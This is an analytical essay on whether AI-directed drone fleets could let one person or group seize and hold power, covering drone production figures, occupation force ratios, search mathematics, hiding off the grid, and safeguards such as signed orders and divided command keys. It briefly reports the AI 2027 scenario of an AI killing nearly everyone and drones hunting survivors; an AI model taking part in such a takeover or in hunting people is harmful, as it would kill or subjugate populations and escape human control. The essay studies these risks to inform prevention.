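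In November the Pentagon announced that the programme had moved forward, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether each one reduced the operator's workload. The Pentagon will publish the results only when the competition ends, so outsiders don't yet know how many vehicles one operator managed or how often the operator had to step in.

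In a related American demonstration in January, just four drones, one leading and three expendable, struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The Pentagon's narrator said the leading drone would identify the targets, but the contractor, Auterion, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated them. Under the Pentagon's definitions, whether the swarm was autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selected the targets.

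Chinese companies have flown displays of more than 30,000 coordinated drones, according to *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026). But drones in such displays generally follow a flight plan prepared in advance, and they don't have to operate under fire.

On-board targeting works best on things that look distinctive. Gupta and Reddie describe Zhousidun, a Chinese image dataset for training software to find the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. That equipment looks much the same from day to day. Dissidents are harder to identify by sight because they look like everyone else, so a fleet that can fight a navy may still be unable to police a town.

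A single human supervisor would become a bottleneck long before the fleet reached ten million drones. If each drone needed one human decision an hour and each decision took 30 seconds, one supervisor could handle 120 drones, and ten million drones would need about 83,000 supervisors. One person working around the clock could make a decision for each drone only once every nine and a half years. A lone commander would therefore have to leave almost every decision to AI, including whom to shoot. Amodei imagines the same arrangement, with powerful AI on each drone and an even more powerful AI coordinating them all. The commander would then depend completely on that AI obeying him.

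He would also have to decide what the drones do when they lose contact. If they stop, an enemy can halt them by jamming the signal, but if they carry on, he can't call them back. The Pentagon wants its software to keep working when jamming or terrain blocks the signal, and to show the operator which vehicles he can still reach, "preventing false assumptions of control".

### The American build-up

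Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", and that the Pentagon wants to establish it by 1 October 2027. Congress still has to pass the necessary legislation. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command.

In July the Pentagon put most of its drone purchasing and research under one office, according to The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV*. The armed services kept control of programs for drone aircraft heavier than about 1,300 pounds, and the Navy kept control of its ship-sized drone vessels.

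Neither change puts the fleet under a single controller. The new command would still answer to the president and depend on Congress for money, and the Pentagon is creating military careers for specialists in autonomous warfare. Shared software is the greater danger, because if most of the fleet eventually took its orders through one orchestrator program, that program would be a single point of failure.

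The fleet is still small. The main purchasing programme, Drone Dominance, buys cheap one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target. The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 after a first round of trials, plans to buy about 60,000 after a second, and wants more than 200,000 by 2027 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Military operators flew the drones in the second round, and the published totals don't list fully autonomous drones separately, so it is safest to treat these as orders for remotely piloted drones, some of which may steer themselves part of the way.

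Hegseth said in October that the department would deal with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems that year and millions in later years, and he asked for roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). In December 2025, the Army promised tens of thousands of drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027, with $1 billion to pay for about 340,000 over two years. At that price, about $2,900 per drone, ten million would cost about $29 billion. A rich country could therefore afford ten million simple attack drones, the number Amodei gives, but drones that could patrol without a pilot would probably cost much more.

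Deliveries have been slower than promised. Replicator, an earlier programme to buy thousands of highly autonomous drones quickly, missed a key goal, according to Defense One (2026). ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that in 2026 the Pentagon's new drone office sent American forces in the Middle East just over 1,300 one-way attack drones, about 100 unmanned boats and underwater vessels, and more than 24,000 systems for stopping enemy drones.

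### Production in Ukraine, Russia and China

Most of the drones in the Ukrainian and Russian figures are FPV ("first-person view") drones, small craft that a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. Some newer models are semi-autonomous and guide themselves over the last stretch once the pilot has picked a target. None of the public totals counts fully autonomous drones separately.

*Ukraine.* In January a deputy defence minister said Ukraine planned to make more than seven million drones of all kinds in 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Мільйони дронів за рік* (2026). The same month, *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026) reported an official estimate that more than 160 companies could together make that many. President Zelensky has since claimed ten million drones a year, with 20 million to come, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire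 jusqu’à 20 millions de drones*. Independent analysts expect only five or six million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque*. The figures may differ partly because some officials count what factories could make with enough money, while the analysts estimate what factories will make.

Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) is about drones that the ministry ordered and received, not production. Deliveries were almost 3.7 times the earlier level, which is a rise of about 270 per cent, not the 370 per cent in the headline.

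*Russia.* The two main estimates of Russia's drone production come from Ukrainian intelligence and differ by a factor of at least four. Censor.NET's *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones* gives a Russian plan for 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, while TechRadar puts output at 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. Output may fall far short of the plan, and Ukraine has reasons to overstate the threat when it asks for aid and understate it when it reports success.

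*China.* Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make between 8 and 15 million drones in 2026. TechRadar puts the number at about two million a year, nearly all of them basic civilian models. A government could convert some of those factories to make weapons. Neither figure is a count of autonomous weapons, though, because a person normally flies a civilian drone or sets its route.

Annual production also differs from the size of a standing fleet, because drones are used up in fighting. According to Ferguson, Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, or about 3.7 to 7.3 million a year. At that rate, it would use up ten million drones in roughly one and a half to three years, mainly to hold one front against one enemy.

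### How many it takes to occupy a country

A common rule says that an occupying or counterinsurgent force needs at least 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. The US Army and Marine Corps included it in their counterinsurgency manual in 2006. For the world's 8.3 billion people, the rule gives

8,300,000,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 166,000,000

security personnel. Ten million drones come to about 1.2 per 1,000 people, so each drone would have to do the work of about 17 people.

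The table applies the rule and some actual ratios to the world's population, and shows how many people ten million drones could cover if each drone replaced one person.

| Ratio per 1,000 people | Where it comes from | Needed for the whole world | People that ten million could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The rule | 166 million | 500 million |
| about 6 | Foreign troops in Iraq, 2007 | 50 million | 1.7 billion |
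| about 5 | American troops in Japan, end of 1945 | 42 million | 2 billion |
| about 2.4 | Police in the United States | 20 million | 4.2 billion |

By this count, ten million drones are more than enough to occupy the United States, which has fewer than 350 million people, but far too few to occupy the world. A fleet of this size would be much more useful for seizing one large country than for governing every country.

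The rule has weak support. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, made the ratio well known in 1995 by comparing a handful of cases, including the British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman later examined 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War. He found that denser forces tended to do better, but not that 20 per 1,000 was a threshold.

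The occupations of Japan and Iraq show why a single estimate of the force needed to control a country is unreliable. The ratio of foreign troops to inhabitants was similar in both, but Japan stayed peaceful while Iraq had a violent insurgency. Japan's emperor had told his people to accept defeat and its civil service kept working, whereas the occupiers of Iraq dissolved the army and dismissed many officials. A controller might need very few drones to take over a working state whose police and tax offices still obeyed, but even ten million might not be enough for one country if the controller had to replace the police and officials.

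### How much of a soldier a drone replaces

Small drones don't need sleep, but they spend much of their time charging. A drone that flies for 30 minutes and then charges for an hour is in the air for eight hours a day, about as long as a soldier's shift. In a fleet of ten million such drones, about 3.3 million would be in the air at once, or one for every 2,500 people in the world.

A drone on this schedule flies 16 times a day, so a battery that lasts for 500 charges would need replacing after about a month. People or robots would have to fit ten million new batteries a month across the fleet. Electricity would be a smaller problem. If each charge took 80 watt-hours, the fleet would need an average of about 530 megawatts, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

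A drone can cross a town in minutes and see several streets at once, so it might replace many foot soldiers in watching and chasing people. It could save battery power by landing on a roof and watching from there. A ruler would not need a drone for every citizen if people believed that one could arrive at any moment.

Besides watching and chasing people, soldiers and police in an occupation search cellars, check papers, guard prisoners, question witnesses and persuade frightened people to inform on their neighbours. Suppose a shopkeeper hides rifles under his floor. A flying drone might see him carry in a long parcel, but it can't lift the floorboards or arrest him. Unless the ruler can send a person or a capable ground robot, he has to leave the shopkeeper alone or kill him on suspicion. Killing often on suspicion would frighten many people, but it would also give cautious people a reason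 to resist, because obedience would no longer keep them safe.

Ground robots already do some of a soldier's work. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in May 2026 that they handled more than 60 per cent of the army's supply transport, evacuated wounded soldiers and laid mines, according to *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones*. Novyny.LIVE's *Сырский* reports that Ukraine's Third Army Corps intends to withdraw a third of its infantry from the front and replace them with robots. This is among the better evidence that machines can replace people who hold ground. But two-thirds of the infantry would stay, and they are defending a front rather than governing a hostile town.

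### What limits drones in war

*Range.* In the first American trials, only 24 per cent of the drones reached 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. A drone with that range that had to return to its base could patrol only within 7.5 kilometres of it, an area of about 177 square kilometres. Covering France would take more than 3,000 bases, even if none of their patrol areas overlapped.

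Ukrainian drones have hit targets more than 2,000 kilometres inside Russia, but longer-range drones are much scarcer than short-range ones. Ukraine reported that its drones hit more than 160,700 targets in April 2026, while its medium-range weapons hit only 424 targets at distances of 20 to 250 kilometres.

Fog blinds drones' cameras, strong wind grounds small drones, and cold makes their batteries run down faster. In November 2025, Russian troops used thick fog to enter the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk with less risk from drones. An occupying force that relied on drones would face the same weather, and the people it was guarding could use the forecast to choose when to act.

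Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots. One solution is to connect the drone to its pilot with a thin fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam from a distance. But the drone still needs a pilot, so a controller would need just as many people. More autonomy solves both problems, so armies have a strong military reason to build the weapons that would best suit a single controller.

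Pilots are targets too. Ukraine says its drones suppressed more than 7,700 Russian pilot positions in April. A controller with only a few command posts would have fewer sites to protect, but losing one could ground a large part of the fleet.

Ukraine made more than 1,500 interceptor drones a day in December 2025 and January 2026 to shoot down Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones, according to *Ukraine produces over 1,500 anti-Shahed drones daily* (UNN, 2026). Russia has ordered more than 100,000 drones for 2026, which Ukraine's military intelligence regards as an attempt to exhaust the country's air defences, according to *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026). At the December and January rate, Ukraine would make about 550,000 interceptors a year, or about five for each of 100,000 Russian drones, though many interceptors miss.

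Russia is responding with faster, jet-powered drones, which are harder for propeller-driven interceptors to catch. According to Zelensky, it plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026). The US budget request for Drone Dominance includes $14.4 billion for countering unmanned systems, alongside $16.9 billion for buying them.

*Spare parts and new designs.* A fleet needs a constant supply of motors, cameras and propellers. Many of the world's drone parts come from China, so a controller elsewhere would need his own supply chain or China's cooperation. He would also have to keep changing his designs, because Ukrainian product cycles now take weeks, according to Ferguson. A stockpile of ten million identical drones might become much less useful once opponents found a weakness in the design.

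AI could ease several of these limits. Amodei expects it to make one country's drones far better than its rivals', speed up their manufacture and help them resist electronic attack. Designs and software would probably improve soonest. Longer range requires better batteries or engines, and a network of bases requires land and construction, so those limits might last longer.

### When rivals have fleets too

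Both sides in Ukraine have enormous numbers of drones, and neither has won. Ferguson describes the front as a zone 20 miles wide where people often survive for only minutes. Drones keep the enemy out of this zone but don't govern it, because hardly anyone can live there. Russia still sends infantry to take territory, now often in groups of only a few people, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

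Ferguson expects huge drone fleets, run by military AI in large data centres, to give major powers an advantage over small countries, much as a few giant firms came to dominate the internet. But he also thinks many second-rank powers will build significant fleets, because drone designs, explosives, chips and open AI models are already widespread and easy to hide. If both predictions are right, a major power could defeat most of its neighbours but would struggle to disarm them all.

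Amodei considers the objection that defenders could use their own drones to stop an attacker's, and answers that without comparably powerful AI they could not match the quality or quantity of the attacker's fleet. This answer is good if the attacker's AI is far ahead, but weaker if the gap is small, because a defender doesn't need the best drones to inflict more losses than an occupier will accept.

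Other countries' drone fleets would do little to protect people who live under the controller. Amodei warns that even if several powers with advanced AI balanced one another, each could repress its own population.

### Evidence that machines alone could hold territory

The clearest evidence would be an inhabited town that one group controlled for many months with almost no people. For a town of 50,000, the usual rule calls for 1,000 security personnel. That rule would no longer be reliable if a dozen people and a fleet of machines kept order there through a winter, while residents resisted and outsiders jammed signals and sent interceptors. The count of people would have to include mechanics, suppliers and any local police who cooperated. The machines would also have to arrest people alive and keep the shops open and the taxes coming in, since an empty town would show only that they could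 drive people out.

Nobody should run that experiment on real residents, so the evidence will probably come from partial tests. Armies could test most of the skills in training towns with volunteers. The Orchestrator results may show how many vehicles one operator can direct and how often he has to intervene. A rise from four vehicles per operator to 400 would be a large advance, but ten million drones would still need 25,000 operators.

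Ukraine may provide stronger evidence. If the Third Army Corps withdraws a third of its infantry and its positions hold through bad weather, machines will have replaced some of the people who hold ground. Analysts would then need to know how many mechanics, planners and drone crews the corps added behind the front. If 1,000 technicians replaced 1,000 infantry, fewer people would be in danger, but the commander would still need the cooperation of just as many.

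## Whether going off the grid would protect anyone

Some people who fear what AI may bring consider going off the grid, perhaps to a remote cabin, because even a ruler whose machines could control every town might miss someone in a forest. Others reply that drones and sensors would find them anyway.

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, an AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Drones then kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, quotes the passage in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) to dispute it. A writer using the name A. Nobody argues at greater length that people could not hide, in an Effective Altruism Forum essay about why billionaires would not survive. According to the essay,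 data alone would locate most people, and drones with thermal cameras, motion detection and pattern analysis would find the rest. It offers no measurements to support this.

Both texts are about an AI trying to kill everyone, which is much harder than ruling them. A search that missed one person in twenty would be a failure for such an AI but more than good enough for most dictators.

### What a person leaves behind

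Leaving the power grid is easier than avoiding surveillance. Stanford Law School describes a family in Washington, D.C., that gets all its household energy from one solar panel in the back yard, and contrasts this with the difficulty of avoiding a city's cameras, tag readers and surveillance aircraft. Berens recalls in *Off the grid* that not carrying a phone used to prevent some kinds of tracking. But an American company now offers shops drones that can follow a suspected shoplifter's car.

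A woman who moves to a remote cabin stops producing most new records, but she still gives off heat, needs a roof, makes smoke if she cooks with wood, and wears a path between the door and the stream. She also has to get food and medicine from somewhere, and her sister's phone could reveal where she is.

A phone that goes silent can also help identify someone who has gone into hiding. Suppose 50 million people carry phones, and 50,000 of the phones go silent on a given day because their owners broke, lost or replaced them. If 100 people leave for the woods the same day, only about one in 500 of the silent phones belongs to a fugitive. But a month later, nearly all the other owners will have new phones. If 500 of them are still offline for ordinary reasons, the fugitives make up a sixth of a list of 600 names, and the police can visit every address.

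### What old records give away

Leaving the grid doesn't erase earlier records. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization* (2025) studied the anonymised movements of 100,000 people in Japan. After working out the real places and dates, the researchers checked whether a few random points from one person's record, each a place and a time, also appeared together in anyone else's. One point singled out about 13 per cent of people, two points about 97 per cent, and three points nearly everyone.

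*A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) reports the well-known result that four location points single out 95 per cent of phone users. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found a lower figure in a different dataset, nearly 75 per cent with four points and a maximum of about 80 per cent. Being one of many millions of people gives little protection. According to *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, movements are still highly distinctive when the records are only accurate to about a square kilometre and an hour.

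These tests make the task look easier than it is, because the known points come from the same record that has to be found. A real investigator's sightings come from another source and may not match that record. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) describes a comparison of seven methods for matching records to people, in which the best identified only 20 per cent.

A ruler would seldom have to work out whose phone records he had, since phone companies usually know their customers' names. The old records would be more useful for showing a person's habits. If a woman who has gone off the grid used to spend a week in the same valley every August, or often stayed overnight with one friend, he would know where to start looking. Detectives have always looked into the habits of a few suspects in this way, and the surveillance that worries Amodei would let a ruler do it for everybody.

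### What sensors can see from above

Satellites are better at finding a house than a person. In the sharpest commercial pictures each pixel covers about 30 centimetres, so an adult fills only a pixel or two from overhead. The company Planet photographs nearly all land about once a day, but at roughly three metres per pixel, which may show a new clearing but not a person. Sharper satellites can photograph only part of the world each day, and a satellite in low orbit stays over any one place for only minutes. Cloud also blocks ordinary cameras. *SaRNet* (2021) describes a three-week search of satellite images for a missing paraglider pilot in the western United States. An open paraglider is about ten metres across, so a person without one would be much harder to spot.

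Radar works at night and through cloud. It is good at finding vehicles, ships and metal roofs, and some long-wavelength radars can detect objects through leaves. A person on foot in a forest gives a weak signal that is easy to confuse with the surroundings, and radar from the air can't detect someone inside a cave.

*Wide-area aerial video* lets investigators follow people backwards in time. In 2020 Baltimore's police had a contractor fly aircraft that each photographed about 32 square miles once a second. People appeared only as dots, but an analyst could trace a dot from a shooting back to a house. While the programme ran, the aircraft covered most of the city for about 12 hours a day, weather permitting. A federal appeals court ruled against it in 2021, but a single controller could ignore such a ruling. Watching all the world's land this way at once would take about 1.8 million aircraft,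 plus replacements for those refuelling.

Thermal cameras are the usual suggestion for how drones would find people in the wild. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) explains that a warm body often stands out strongly against a natural background, especially in poor light. But leaves block the view, and trees heated by the sun can look as warm as people.

Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2020), in *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning*, found a way to make people hidden by leaves easier to detect. A drone takes thermal pictures from many positions above the trees, and software aligns them on the forest floor and combines them, so a person on the ground stays sharp while the branches above blur. On a measure that combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its alarms are right, the detector scored 24.8 per cent with single pictures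 and 92.2 per cent with combined ones.

### Searching all the land on Earth

The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out the basic theory of search for the US Navy during the Second World War. For a search along random paths, the chance of finding something is

P = 1 − exp(−wvt/A)

where *w* is the width of the strip a searcher sees, *v* is the speed, *t* is the total searching time and *A* is the area. The quantity *wvt/A* is called the coverage. A coverage of 1 means that the searchers have swept an area equal to the whole.

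The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) divides the searcher's path, of length *vt*, into *n* equal pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of *wvt/n*, so its chance of missing the target is 1 − *wvt/(nA)*. If the pieces lie independently of one another, the chance that they all miss is that number to the power *n*, which approaches exp(−*wvt/A*) as *n* grows. At a coverage (*wvt/A*) of 1, the searchers find the target only 63 per cent of the time, because they have flown over some places more than once and others not at all.

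Suppose a drone scans a strip 200 metres wide and flies at 54 kilometres an hour. It sweeps 10.8 square kilometres an hour, and a million such drones sweep 10.8 million. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, including Antarctica, so the fleet needs about 14 hours in the air to sweep an equal area, which is a coverage of 1. After about 41 hours, coverage reaches 3 and the chance of having found any given person is 95 per cent. In his CBS News interview, Amodei spoke of ten million drones, ten times as many as in this example.

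A systematic search with a perfect camera would do better than Koopman's formula predicts, finding everyone who stayed still in one pass. The U.S. Coast Guard treats the formula as a lower limit for organised searches, but adds that it may be a reasonable estimate once navigation errors, bad weather and other surprises disrupt the plan. The formula also suits cases where a fugitive hears the drones and moves.

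### When the camera misses people

The formula assumes the drone detects everyone in its strip. Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*, tested this on a Croatian mountain. They sent 78 volunteers on a treasure hunt over about 1.5 square kilometres, flew drones above them, and checked how many of the people in the pictures the software detected.

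The result depended on how much ground each pixel covered. In an earlier trial with 28 people, the software found about 95 per cent of them when a pixel covered less than a centimetre, and only 14 per cent when it covered more than six. The sharpest camera in these trials took images 5,280 pixels across, so if it photographed a strip 200 metres wide, each pixel would cover 3.8 centimetres. At about that level of detail, the software found 78 per cent of people in the earlier trial, but it found 37 per cent in the treasure hunt, where the detail was slightly finer.

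None of these volunteers was hiding, but Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, filmed a person who stayed still in earth-coloured clothes, from heights of 30 to 117 metres. The software's 16 best guesses included that person in at most 7.5 per cent of the pictures, and in some clips they never did.

A camera that notices half the people in a 200-metre strip finds about as many as a perfect camera covering a 100-metre strip. The table applies this to the million drones, with each flying about eight hours a day because of charging, as in the earlier discussion of drone fleets.

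| Who the drones are looking for | Noticed in the strip | Found at 14 flying hours | Flying hours for 95% | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with a perfect camera | 100% | 63% | 41 | 5 |
| People in the earlier Croatian trial | 78% | 54% | 53 | 7 |
| People on the treasure hunt | 37% | 31% | 112 | 14 |
| A still person in earth colours | 7.5% | 7% | 552 | 69 |

Even the last row is only ten weeks, which seems to support the people who say nobody could hide. But it assumes that each pass gives a fresh chance of success. A man in a cave is invisible on the first pass and still invisible on the fortieth. If a share *h* of fugitives are somewhere the cameras can't see, the chance of finding any given one is

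P = (1 − h) × (1 − exp(−coverage))

With *h* at 10 per cent, the result never rises above 90 per cent, however long the drones fly. Cellars, attics, mines and ordinary houses all hide people from drones overhead, but a neighbour could still discover a fugitive in a friend's spare room by noticing the extra shopping.

### Batteries, trees and false alarms

A drone that flies for half an hour at 54 kilometres an hour can go 13.5 kilometres from its base and return. Covering the world's land with circles of that radius would take about 260,000 bases, even with no overlap, so a million drones would allow about four per base. A typical spot would be nine kilometres from a base, and flying there and back would use two-thirds of a drone's battery. The drone on the Croatian mountain, flying lower and slower, searched only about four square kilometres an hour.

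Forest slows the search far more. Venkat and Anjali report that a later version of Schedl's system, which processed the pictures on the drone, found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alarm. The drone flew about 35 metres up at one metre per second, the people had to stay still, and eight flights covered about six hectares. At that rate, one pass over the world's roughly four billion hectares of forest would take about 5.3 billion flights. A million drones, each making 16 flights a day, would need about eleven months.

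But knowing which valley to search would help the ruler much more than having faster drones. A thousand drones could search a hundred square kilometres of forest in 20 hours, making about 13,300 flights in total.

False alarms would also limit the search. The best setup that Venkat and Anjali tested on pictures from mountain searches found 54 per cent of people, with 0.64 false detections per picture. If each picture covered two hectares, one pass over all land would produce about 4.8 billion false alarms. At ten seconds each, people would need 13 million hours to check them. AI could check them much more cheaply, or send a drone down for a closer look, so advanced AI would probably remove this limit.

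Today's software is far from reliably finding people in the wilderness. After Patricia Wu-Murad disappeared while hiking in Japan in 2023, researchers ran two detection programs on 18,759 pictures from the search. Neither produced a useful lead, and one missed members of the search team while it marked bushes and rocks as people. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023) contrasts this search, over densely forested mountains, with a successful one in Poland, where the missing hiker was on his feet in the open. A fugitive would try to hide in terrain more like the forest in Japan.

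A drone that finds a person must also identify them, because most people outdoors are not fugitives and a dissident looks much like a shepherd from above. A ruler could compare each sighting with the positions of registered phones and investigate only people without one. This works well only in a country where nearly everyone carries a phone, since otherwise it would also flag many herders and farmers.

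### Three people who hid for years

Osama bin Laden escaped from American forces in Afghanistan in December 2001 and lived until May 2011, the last several years in a large house in Abbottabad, close to Pakistan's military academy. He stayed indoors or behind high walls and relied on couriers for his messages. The CIA found the house in 2010 by following one of them. The house looked suspicious because it was expensive but had no telephone or internet line, and its occupants burned their own rubbish. The Americans watched a tall man walk in the garden for months, but never confirmed from above who he was.

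Eric Rudolph, who bombed the 1996 Atlanta Olympics and two abortion clinics, evaded capture for five years in the mountains of North Carolina. At its peak, the search involved about 200 federal agents, dogs, and helicopters with heat sensors. Thick forest and rough ground hid him, and some local people were reluctant to help the government. In May 2003, a young policeman on a routine patrol caught him behind a grocery shop in the town of Murphy, where he had been looking for food in the bins.

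Christopher Knight walked into the woods in Maine in 1986 and lived in a tent for 27 years, a few minutes' walk from the nearest holiday cabins. He never lit a fire, because the smoke might have revealed where he was. He broke into cabins and a summer camp about a thousand times, mostly for food. In 2013 a game warden put an alarm in the summer camp's kitchen and caught him on his next visit.

Sensors, investigators' time and political will mattered to different degrees in these cases. Sensors were the main limit in the search for Rudolph, since the government wanted him badly and had plenty of people looking. In the search for bin Laden, the main limits were investigators' time and luck. For years the CIA had scraps of information about a courier but didn't know his real name or where he lived. In Knight's case the main limit was political will, because thefts of batteries and frozen dinners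 don't justify a manhunt.

AI would do most to relax the limit on investigators' time. It could read every old interview and phone record about a fugitive's friends, and keep doing so for ten years. Cheap drones flying slowly over the treetops would relax the limit on sensors, but only in places small enough to search. Political will depends partly on cost. If a search no longer takes 200 agents, a ruler might hunt people whom no democratic police force would bother to pursue.

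All three men gave themselves away through supplies or other people, rather than being spotted by an aircraft in an area search. This suggests that sensors near food, roads and relatives would catch more fugitives than drones over empty land, and that a recluse with enough stored food might last a long time. Three famous cases can't show the usual odds of capture, though, because these men are famous for lasting so long, and people who were never found don't appear in the record.

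### Would a ruler bother?

People living off the grid would pose no threat to the group in control, but that might not keep them safe. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm*, an online post about hostile AI, recommends being as harmless as possible, on the grounds that a god wouldn't bother to kill ants. One commenter replied that people kill a great many ants. A ruler might also want the land a hermit lives on.

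Rulers have often chased runaways because they needed their labour. In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, the political scientist James Scott argues that for centuries people in the hills of South-East Asia kept away from the lowland kingdoms, which wanted them as taxpayers, soldiers and slaves. He thinks roads, helicopters and modern communications largely ended this after 1945. A ruler with an AI workforce would have less reason to bring people back or to keep them alive, and might still hunt a few to discourage others from leaving.

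Concealment would improve too. Soldiers already use cloaks that hide body heat for a while, and better designs would follow if drones were searching for everyone. A fugitive whose phone would look suspicious if it went silent could leave it with someone who carried it to work each day, though she would then depend on that person. Heated dummies could waste a searcher's time, since each one costs far less than the flights needed to check it. These methods help most against a search from above and do little if a friend informs on the fugitive.

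In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects more broadly that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are. If the strongest AI could cover the world in factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest could fit buildings with air filters and sensors. He estimates that cleaner air, instant detection of infection and stronger immunity could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. A biological attack might then fail, and that possibility could be enough to deter it.

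Buterin's defences depend on three conditions: local security forces are outside the attacker's control, the attacker can't disable them by hacking, and the public still wants to defend itself. A single controller's own country would fail the first condition from the start, but other countries might meet all three. The strongest objection to the claim that nobody could escape is therefore that people could cross the border into a rival state with its own drones, which can shelter millions, far more than could hide in forests or caves. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them.

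To escape abroad, refugees would have to leave before the ruler closed the border, which drones would help him do. They would also need a foreign country to go to, and there would be none if one controller governed the whole world.

### Staying alive, staying free and regaining a say

Hiding can keep a person alive. Knight survived 27 winters, and a ruler who didn't care about such people might never look for them.

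Hiding gives a much poorer kind of freedom, because anyone who has to plan their life around the movements of the ruler's drones is still, to some extent, living under his rule. Knight gave no orders and took none, but he couldn't light a fire, see a doctor or walk down a road in daylight without risking discovery. A family would find this harder than one man did. In 1978 Soviet geologists flying over a remote part of Siberia found the Lykovs, a religious family who had lived there alone for some 40 years, after spotting the mountainside garden that fed them.

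Regaining a say in government is hardest of all, because politics requires contact with other people. An opposition has to recruit members, agree on plans and tell the public what it wants, and the ruler can try to trace every message. Bin Laden tried to direct an organisation from hiding, and the CIA found him by tracking the man who carried his letters. The campaigns that Chenoweth and Stephan studied did much better when soldiers or police changed sides, and people who have cut themselves off from others can't persuade them to do that.

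Leaving openly and in large numbers can have more effect. The economist Albert Hirschman originally thought that people who left a failing state weakened those who stayed to protest. After studying the end of East Germany, he concluded that leaving and protest had strengthened each other in 1989. Thousands escaped through Hungary, and seeing them leave helped bring others onto the streets. But the East German government relied on police and soldiers who might refuse to shoot, while a ruler with obedient machines could let the discontented go and lose very little.

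### Fallout and famine

Distance from the ruler doesn't protect anyone from a nuclear war that he starts or provokes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll dropped radioactive ash on Rongelap, a remote atoll about 150 kilometres downwind, and made the islanders ill.

For the first few weeks, shelter matters more than remoteness, so a cellar in a town could be safer than a tent in a forest. By a common rule of thumb, radiation from fallout drops to a tenth with every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. After seven hours it is a tenth as strong as it was after one hour, after two days a hundredth, and after two weeks a thousandth.

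Famine would last far longer and spread further. Soot from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for years, an effect called nuclear winter. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Other scientists think less soot would rise that high, so the figure is very uncertain. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson judged the same year that a few island countries, including Australia and New Zealand, could probably still grow enough food for their people, though both depend on imported fuel.

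Such a country would be a much better refuge than a hidden cabin, because it has farms, roads and several million people who can repair things. Rudolph and Knight lived largely on food that other people had grown, and in a worldwide famine there would be hardly any to steal. The Lykovs grew their own food, but snow ruined their garden in June 1961, and the mother starved so that her children could eat.

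## Proposals to keep AI-run forces out of one group's hands

Hiding would save few people, and people can flee only if they have somewhere to go, so most proposals try to prevent any person or group from gaining sole control. They divide something that sole control would require: the authority to give orders, the machines' obedience, the army's supply of AI, or the technology itself.

### Dividing command

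Nuclear weapons also put overwhelming force in the hands of a few people. Torges thinks the safeguards that nuclear states developed could be adapted for automated armies, and he describes three of them.

*Integrity of command* means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Headquarters might sign each order with a secret digital key, and every drone would use a matching public key to check that the order came from headquarters and that nobody had altered it. A hacker who got into the radio link could then block orders but not forge them. A hacker who stole the secret key could forge orders, so the computers that hold it need strong protection.

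*Containment* limits the damage when one part of the command network falls into the wrong hands. If 10,000 drones were split into 20 equal groups with separate keys, a thief with one key would control only 500 drones. The groups would also need different software, so that one flaw could not expose the whole fleet. This separation is expensive and inconvenient, and the Pentagon's plan to direct mixed fleets through one orchestrator program works against it.

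*Soundness of command* is a check on top leaders' orders. A state can require more than one party to approve using the force, or it can design lower levels of command to refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. American nuclear practice is a weak model because the two-person rule applies to missile crews, but the president can order a launch alone.

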